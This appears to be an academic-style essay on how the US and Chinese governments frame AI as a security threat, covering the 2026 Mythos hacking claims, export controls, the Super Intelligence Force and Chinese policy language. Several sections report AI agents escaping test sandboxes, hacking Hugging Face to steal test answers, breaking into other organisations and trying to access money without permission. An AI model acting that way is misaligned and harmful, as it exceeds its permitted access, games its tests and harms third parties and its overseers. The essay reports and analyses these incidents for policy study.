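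The Economist printed the June remark on 14 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*. About a week later, people on social media wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach, which it had not. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that the remark concerned an exercise in which the NSA tested its own defences. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said taking the quotation literally would be a mistake. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats.

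On 23 June, an unnamed American official gave the most useful clarification, reported in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. The model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. This account falls well short of the claim that Mythos "broke into" the systems. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

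A claim like Warner's is persuasive partly because the head of the NSA stands behind it. He knows more about the security of classified networks than almost anyone, and he has little reason to exaggerate how weak they are, since protecting them is part of his job. The claim is also persuasive because it lacks detail, so critics have nothing specific to dispute.

The claim's meaning depends on missing details: how many systems the testers tried, whether these were live networks or copies, how much access the model had at the start, and how long skilled people with the same access would have taken. Depending on the answers, the exercise could have exposed a national emergency or been a fast and useful security audit. Members of the intelligence committee can ask Rudd about these details in private, but everyone else has to rely on an unnamed official and a senator's memory of a private conversation.

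Anthropic's secrecy about software flaws is easier to accept than the secrecy of classified test results because it is temporary. Once a flaw is repaired, the company can publish the details and outsiders can check them against the hash. Classified test results may stay secret for decades, long after Congress has decided what to do about them.

The public's inability to check the claim is not enough reason to dismiss it. The safest version to believe is probably the unnamed official's, that Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in systems the government had tried hard to secure.

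### How big was the jump?

On the day Warner spoke, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. It distinguishes finding a flaw from building a working attack that uses it, two skills that much of the alarmed commentary had treated as one.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen standard tests into one index of how well models build attacks, and compared the models' scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

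The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws published by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million worth of free searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

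The monthly count of serious flaws kept rising and reached about 1,550 in June, more than three times the highest figure before the announcement (Epoch AI, 2026). The search was therefore producing results, but the count is still not enough to tell whether they came from a better model or a bigger budget.

Other specialists thought the alarm had gone too far. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony by an industry body, argues that the newest models were roughly in line with earlier trends. Part of its evidence is that Mythos scored 93% on a test of general programming, against a forecast of 87%, but such a test is little guide to hacking ability. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, by the security firm TrustedSec, accepts that the advance was real but denies that attacks by autonomous AI had become the average organisation's main problem.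 Defenders were already losing ground, because attackers had for years been getting faster at using newly published flaws.

A model can be dangerous even if its abilities are in line with the trend. The podcast host Rob Wiblin was evenly split on whether people had overstated Mythos's abilities, but he argued in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the right response depends on what models can do and where they are heading, not on how far one model is ahead of the others. More than 100 security experts and company leaders wrote to the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, concern should shift from Anthropic's model in particular to AI models' hacking abilities in general, which restrictions on one company would do little to change.

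In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) expected open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, to match Mythos eventually. He therefore wanted governments to focus less on export bans and more on fixing their own and private systems. That week the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, had urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

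### What the government did

Officials began with briefings and tests. Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with the government when it announced the model, and demonstrated it to Congress in May, according to ThaiCERT's *U.S. Congress Accelerates Review of "Mythos" AI Model*. FedScoop reported that Kevin Warsh, the nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, told senators in April that the central bank should be forward-looking about models like Mythos.

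On 5 May CAISI, the government's testing centre for AI, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, which CAISI had since renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Mythos scare may have sped up the new agreements, but the programme was already almost two years old.

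Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cyber security on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, describes the version Trump signed on 2 June as narrower, though his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, denied that it had been scaled back. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release. It expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Nine days after the signing, Warner asked for compulsory testing, which the order did not impose. In the *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), he had already dismissed the order as a "rehash" of earlier proposals.

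The order extends technification even though it compels nobody. It relies on classified benchmarks run by the NSA, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models the order covers, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). If outside researchers cannot see the tests, they will find it hard to judge whether the government is worrying about the right models.

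On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public, with safeguards meant to block its use for hacking. A week earlier the company had written that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for such a release and knew of no other developer that did. Anthropic said that testers, including some from the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly, though it expected that someone eventually would. Huamani (2026) reported in *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* that the day after the release Anthropic called for AI to be regulated like aircraft and medicines. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress from early June would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily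 override some state laws.

The export order of 12 June then barred foreigners from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Like the Commerce Department's 2022 letter to Nvidia, it was addressed to a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

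In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that apparently worried officials had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-qualified testers of such models. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had by then added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

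The letter arrived a day after Warner's remark, and some commentators connected the two. There is no good evidence that Rudd's account caused the order, and officials later said they were concerned about Fable's safeguards.

Of these measures, only the export order comes close to being extraordinary. Companies were free to refuse the tests and the June executive order, but the export order compelled a company at once, for reasons the government did not disclose, and in practice it recalled a product from the American public as well as from foreigners. It still falls short on a strict definition because it relied on the wide discretion over exports that Congress had given officials, though probably few legislators had this kind of recall in mind. In August Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) called the power "infrequently used" and raised concerns about process and transparency. Warner had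 done as much as anyone to spread alarm about Mythos, so his concerns show that a person can accept a threat and still object to the measure taken against it.

Other decisions suggest that the administration did not regard AI hacking as a matter of survival. The civilian cyber security agency, CISA, had lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025, and the White House was proposing further cuts to its budget, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026).

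By October, security professionals could apply for access to advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had set up three tiers for them, with stronger tools and fewer blocks for those who qualified, and had moved the Glasswing partners into one of the tiers. The emergency language had mostly gone, but a private company was now deciding who could use these tools, with little public debate about how it should choose.

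## The Super Intelligence Force and the warnings of autumn 2026

In spring 2026 American officials worried about what hackers might do with Claude Mythos. In July they learned that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. In September a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were risking everyone's lives. On 4 October Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by his intelligence chief. Its leaders speak sternly to AI companies, but the duties they oversee are voluntary.

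### Agents outside their test environments

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system had attacked its computers, and days later OpenAI admitted that the attackers were its own models. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* explains that OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, with their safeguards removed. The models were confined to a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They broke out and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to one of the tests instead of solving it. They were loose for several days before OpenAI noticed, and they also hacked other companies.

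Anthropic then checked its own models and found that several had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. One had tried to access money without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed an incident in August and that Anthropic had reported a fourth case by the end of September.

On 7 September Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet about one such episode. Later that month the public learned that OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack American government sites. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

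On 26 September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. Companies also run so many tests that even a low rate of incidents produces a large total. In one set of tests, where escaping the sandbox was the only way to finish the task, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

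The incidents gave people who warned about AI their first dated event with victims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". But the attack was still hard to present as an emergency. As with environmental damage in Wæver's account, nobody had intended the harm. An American company's models had carried out the attack while trying to pass a test, and the damage seems to have been limited.

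Members of Congress responded with bills, including the Frontier Act from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would let the government suspend the development or use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a strong power, but Congress would grant it in advance through ordinary legislation. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The White House took a milder step on 4 August, when it met the leading companies and agreed on a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models, as Nolan (2026) reported. It did not publish the framework.

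### Coxon's resignation and Trump's reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026). He expected systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026).

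Coxon's post is a clearer securitizing move than the 2023 statement on extinction. It has the urgency the statement lacked, and it blames companies by name. The chief executives of two of them had signed the statement. Coxon also had an insider's authority, but he was giving up his position when he posted.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models do what people intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees had confirmed some of what Coxon had written. Hubinger's support made Coxon harder to dismiss, because people who leave a company may have a grievance against it, while Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and had reason to keep quiet. A week later, the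 Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

According to Hopkins, Coxon's post received 104 million views, but views don't measure agreement. Federal action depended most on the agreement of the president, the "enabling audience" in the terms of Balzacq and his colleagues. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He had rejected only the claim about extinction, however, and within weeks he was asking the companies to stop their models from hacking.

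### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control that it asks of companies building frontier models:

1. Controls inside the company that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from getting into other systems.
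2. A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

American companies already manage their accounts in a similar way. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires listed companies to have internal financial controls and an independent audit committee. The act also set up a body to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The accord uses the same structure, but without the inspectors or the penalties. It mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

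Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Dario Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu read the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to the incidents.

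The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and asked Congress to put the new term into law. Researchers often use "superintelligence" in warnings, but under the order the word also covers ordinary software that helps people find a government form. The name "the Jungle" made the Calais camp sound dangerous, whereas the order makes a word for a feared future technology the official label for something the government promotes. The change may also make it harder to write a law about superintelligence in the older sense.

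### Four leaders and 120 days

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). He tasked it with coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in a technology that "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution" (Edwards, *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). He therefore wanted to protect the American lead, as the congressional commissions had, rather than humanity. The task force also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

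It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. He used to be the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and, before that, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the accounting rules that the accord resembles.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic, is a vice chair.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
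- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the civil service.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, that started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The period therefore ends on 12 February 2027. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and similar problems.

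The leaders also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers. It will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological dangers and other technology with both civilian and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The last subject is close to Coxon and Hubinger's worry, although Trump had called the extreme version of it a hoax a month earlier. The leaders did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

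That week the leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". According to Stan, their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The case was minor compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but it concerned the government's own systems.

The Pentagon's AI office also took the new name in November, on Trump's orders. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported on 24 November that outside experts wanted the office to publish more about its work, as it had under its old name.

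### What "will not be tolerated" can mean

A director of national intelligence coordinates the country's spy agencies and has no power to regulate companies. Putting one in charge makes AI look like a matter for spies and soldiers, and the leaders' warning sounds like an order. But companies have only promised to report incidents on time, so reporting one late would not break a new law.

The task force's members still have the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and since the late 1990s it has sued companies that broke their published privacy promises. It could try the same argument against a company that signed the accord in public and then ignored it, though a court might find the accord's promises too vague. Such a lawsuit would be ordinary law enforcement. The Commerce Department, which is not one of the task force's leaders, showed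 in June that it could use export controls to shut off a model within hours.

Michael's position is more awkward because Anthropic is expected to report its failures to him, and he wrote the memo calling it a supply-chain risk. Fear of him may lead the company to report promptly or to say as little as possible. In American aviation, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence since 1976. NASA runs that system because pilots were unlikely to trust the regulator, which could take away their licences. The task force, by contrast, has given the job of receiving reports to an official who recently punished one of the companies that will be reporting.

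### A step towards emergency powers?

The Super Intelligence Force can be read as preparing the government for emergency measures. To act quickly against a dangerous model, officials would need to know what had gone wrong and whom to call, and the reporting system would give them this information. The Paris School would pay more attention to this system than to Trump's speeches, since officials who receive incident reports every week may come to treat AI companies as something to be watched. The administration has also shown, through the June order against Anthropic and the unpublished August framework, that it is willing to act at short notice or in secret.

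But the main element of securitization is missing, because Trump has denied the gravest version of the threat and asked for no new powers. His task force includes the heads of the consumer protection and personnel agencies, who would be unusual choices for an emergency command. The lack of a request for new powers is limited evidence, because Trump already has wide powers over exports and military suppliers and may not need more.

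The other reading is that the task force keeps AI in ordinary politics. Governments often respond to a worrying event with a committee, a deadline and a report, either to get advice or to gain time. OpenAI's decision to pause training also made a government order less urgent. This reading fits the evidence better, although there has been little of the open argument that Wæver wanted. The companies agreed their duties with the president, and the rules for reviewing models are secret. Congress has its own bills, but the task force answers to the White House.

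Two later decisions would help to tell the readings apart: whether the science advisers' report is published, and whether any compulsory reporting comes from a law Congress has debated or from an order citing national security.

### American primacy as an argument against safety rules

In November, Trump moved from dismissing the danger of AI to accepting that some of it needed managing. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His condition that America stay ahead had not changed since he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

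Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that this condition works against safety. If American primacy in technology is a national security need, the administration can oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous. Sears would have recognised this pattern, in which fear of a rival outweighs fear of the technology. It also shifts the burden of proof to supporters of a safety rule, who must show that the rule will not make the country lose its lead, while opponents need only suggest that it might.

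There is good evidence that the administration reasons this way. Even for the June order on hacking, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) listed keeping the country's lead in AI among the aims. Trump's instructions to the task force mention the lead first. But he had other reasons to oppose regulation, including a general dislike of it and close ties to the industry, so he might have resisted safety rules even without competition from China. Concern for the lead also did not prevent the June order against Anthropic.

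The same premise can also support oversight. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) start from the view that frontier AI has become a strategic national asset, and argue for independent oversight after the escapes from test environments. A government that depends on a technology has good reason to check that its makers can control it. Rules on containment and reporting may slow developers only a little, so a concern for primacy is a much weaker objection to them than to slowing down unilaterally.

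This argument is even weaker against a joint slowdown, because the United States would keep its lead if China slowed down too. The employees who wrote in July accepted that no single company or country could safely hold back alone, so they asked for ways to verify that everyone was complying. The American and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI in September, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, but a dialogue is far from an agreement that either could verify.

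### Rules like those for uranium and anthrax

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, goes much further than the accord. It would treat frontier AI the way governments treat nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens.

American law on both is strict. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor or hold enriched uranium, and the commission can inspect its sites and order it to stop. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must register with the government, and its staff must pass an FBI security check before handling it. The laboratory must immediately report any loss, theft or release, and can be penalized if it does not. OpenAI could not lawfully have kept quiet about the German forum for weeks under a similar rule for AI agents.

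Most of the measures in these comparisons are routine, although the comparisons sound more alarming than anything in the accord. Regulators have licensed reactors and inspected laboratories for decades without suspending anyone's normal rights. A licensing system could impose binding duties without declaring an emergency, whereas the Super Intelligence Force looks like an emergency measure but imposes only voluntary duties.

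American nuclear controls were once less ordinary, however. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the fissile material in the country, and information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment it was created. Congress let private companies run reactors under licence in 1954 and own the fuel in 1964. The present system is therefore partly the result of desecuritization. Treating AI like nuclear material could mean either the state monopoly of 1946 or the later licensing system, which would affect AI companies very differently.

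AI models resemble pathogens more than uranium in one practical respect. A stolen model or sample of bacteria can be copied until nobody knows how much exists, whereas uranium is scarce and officials can weigh it. For models, strict control over who has access therefore matters more than counting. Strict control would require the administration to reverse its policy, since Trump's order of 2 June expressly ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models.

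## How the Chinese state presents AI as a security matter

Leaders of the Chinese Communist Party have described AI in the language of security for nearly a decade. The party faces no competitive elections or independent courts, so it is harder to say whose agreement it needs than in the United States, where officials who wanted security measures for AI had to deal with legislators, judges and companies that could object in public. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might one day threaten human survival, while the government continued to prepare a fairly ordinary law.

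### Whom does a one-party state need to persuade?

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government securitizes AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. The government depends on their efforts because it can order a province to build a data centre but cannot order engineers to invent a better chip. In the Copenhagen School's model, a government presents an issue as a threat to win permission to break rules. On Zeng's account, Beijing mainly wants effort, which makes sense because few rules bind it in the first place.

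Zeng traced the security language in official Chinese discourse on AI to two older worries, both intensified by rivalry with the United States. One is technological weakness. Chinese schoolbooks teach that foreign powers humiliated the country in the nineteenth century partly because it had missed the industrial revolution, so a speaker can present AI as a chance that China must not miss this time. The other is regime security, the party's hold on power. In a later article, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), he found both worries in the Chinese reaction to ChatGPT. Its success suggested that China was falling behind, and a chatbot trained abroad could spread ideas the party rejects.

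Official texts are good evidence of what the state says and whom it addresses, but much weaker evidence that anyone believes it, because people in China have reason to keep their doubts private. A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, is rare evidence of how one person in China views the issue. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes him as writing in September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply to everyone. He shared the official suspicion of American companies, but his concern was fair access rather than national survival. He also broke off a remark about communism because he feared it would not get past the censors.

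Security may also be a smaller theme than Zeng's article suggests. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, by Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, compares 81 official documents that the United States, China and the European Union published between 2016 and mid-2023. The Chinese documents mostly described AI as a historic opportunity for national "rejuvenation", and gave more space to the economy and society than to military uses. The American ones were more confrontational. This does not refute Zeng, since a speaker can present a missed opportunity as a danger, and a government may keep its military plans out of public documents. But a study that looks for securitization will tend to give it more prominence than a broader comparison would.

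Zeng expected security language to push China towards an inward-looking technological nationalism that would harm its AI industry. This prediction has held up poorly for AI models. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, reported in 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), found that Chinese open models had 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American ones.

### From local competition to central coordination

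Many scholars of China doubt that the country has a single AI strategy. According to the theory of fragmented authoritarianism, policy results from competition and bargaining among ministries, provinces and companies. The 2017 national AI plan fits this description. It used urgent language about national security and competitiveness, but left much of the work to local governments, with instructions to "forcefully develop new AI industries".

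According to *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025), local governments took this instruction as permission to compete with each other within the centre's red lines, and they put AI's economic potential ahead of national security and defence. They accepted the message and used it for their own purposes. In a one-party state this may be the most common way for an audience to resist, because nobody has to disagree with Beijing openly.

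The results disappointed the central government, which had aimed for China to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025. Estimates for 2024 put the figure at about 30%. From 2022 onwards, planning documents emphasized central coordination more. Bartley attributes the change largely to competition with the United States, including US controls on chip exports. In what Bartley calls a hybrid model, the party now directs government, industry and research more closely in chips, advanced computing and AI, while local competition continues where ordinary market incentives dominate.

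However, central control does not prove securitization. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticised local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries, but he complained of duplication and waste, which are ordinary economic concerns. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, also describe a cycle rather than the shift Bartley sees. In their account, leaders favour control or growth depending on how they judge China's technology and economy at the time, so the tightening of 2022 could reverse.

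### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese term for a seat belt and in the name of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, English speakers saw a change of policy, but a Chinese translator could use the same word in both names.

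The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China published in 2023, uses *anquan* ("security" or "safety") in several senses within a few paragraphs. It calls for a shared outlook on *anquan* among states, equal weight on development and *anquan*, the protection of social *anquan*, and technology with more *anquan*, reliability and controllability. The first use concerns relations between governments, while the last describes a property of software. Context usually makes the meaning clear, and writers can add "national" when they mean national security. But the phrase about development and *anquan* is ambiguous, because it could refer to product testing, public order or the survival of the state.

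The ambiguity of *anquan* matters because securitization theory separates regulating hazards from defending against threats. An English-speaking official who moves from one to the other normally has to change words, which listeners can notice, whereas a Chinese official can keep using the same word. For example, a 2024 technical standard on basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI lists 31 risks, ranging from inciting the overthrow of the state to infringing copyright and giving inaccurate answers. Companies deal with all of them through the same routine of testing and paperwork. The Paris School would recognise this as security produced by bureaucratic routine. The ambiguity also makes the language of security less alarming, because people see the same word on seat belts and food labels.

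The Chinese title of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, uses the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Interviewed in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), the AI governance specialist Nicolas Miailhe praised the framework for naming both loss of control and malicious users as risks.

Chinese writers also use *anquanhua* (literally "*anquan*-ization"), the standard translation of "securitization", as a critical term. Cai Cuihong and Zhang Luyao (2023), in *系统性困境与方向选择*, list it with fragmentation and the formation of rival camps among the problems of governing cyberspace. Wæver distrusted security language from any government, including his own, whereas Chinese official writing usually criticizes foreign governments for overusing it.

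### Counting which words appear together

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what three governments mean by AI safety. They collected policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's 2023 initiative.

A window 15 terms long then moved through the texts. Guo and Zhang scored each pair of terms by how often both fell inside the same window, using a standard measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

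NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 1 means the two terms always appear together, 0 means they appear together as often as chance would predict, and −1 means they never appear together. The researchers removed weak links to leave a network for each government, but kept some links to very common terms such as "AI" and "safety", which the formula scores lower.

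Guo and Zhang then ranked the terms by degree centrality, which measures how many other terms a term is linked to, and by eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to links with well-connected terms. They treated eigenvector centrality as a sign of how a government puts its policy into practice.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan* (0.286) |
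| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment (0.455) | Education (0.437) | Generated content (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| Second closest | Security (0.319) | Reliability (0.342) | Testing (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang concluded that the EU, the United States and China regulate different things under the same name. The EU certifies a product, the United States manages a system's performance in each sector, and China controls a service whose output could disturb social order. If Guo and Zhang are right, governments can sign a declaration on AI safety without agreeing on much.

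The general picture is plausible, but the numbers are fragile. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows. If the window moves one term at a time, a single use of a word appears in 15 windows, so the top American result may come from one sentence. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, or about nine uses by the same calculation, and its score is only slightly higher than those of the next few terms. The European result partly reflects the wording of the AI Act, which repeatedly lists health, safety and fundamental rights together.

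The comparison also counts *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", as one term, while counting the two English words separately. Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" because it connects technical terms with political ones. A word with both meanings would connect them in almost any Chinese text about technology. A fairer test would count the two English words as one term.

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do, and that their data cover a short period. Part of the American sample was out of date by the end of that period because Trump had revoked Biden's order. A network of words also cannot show whether any audience agreed with the texts.

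### A faster law and a warning about survival

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that China would speed up its AI legislation. 凤凰网 reports that the government plans safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. Companies will have to manage risks and disclose incidents and security flaws. They will also get transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", where they can try products under lighter rules. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) pointed out that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

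This is ordinary politics. The agency had also promised a faster law that summer, when its spokesman discussed AI's effects on the economy and jobs, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Most of the alarm in November came from the news site, which explained the timing by pointing to the American models that had broken out of their tests and hacked other organisations.

On 16 November, *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage eleven days later in a shorter version of the essay.

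*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post gives reasons for caution, since some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, and others may read the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

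The essay's requests are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants red lines, early warning systems and assurance that AI stays under human control, but does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay recommends a gradual approach, starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate forecasting, public health and disaster relief. Because it makes no urgent demand, the essay is at most half of a securitizing move. It may matter more as a signal to party officials, the journal's main readers, that they can discuss the danger openly. The scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction similarly wanted their own audience to feel able to discuss it.

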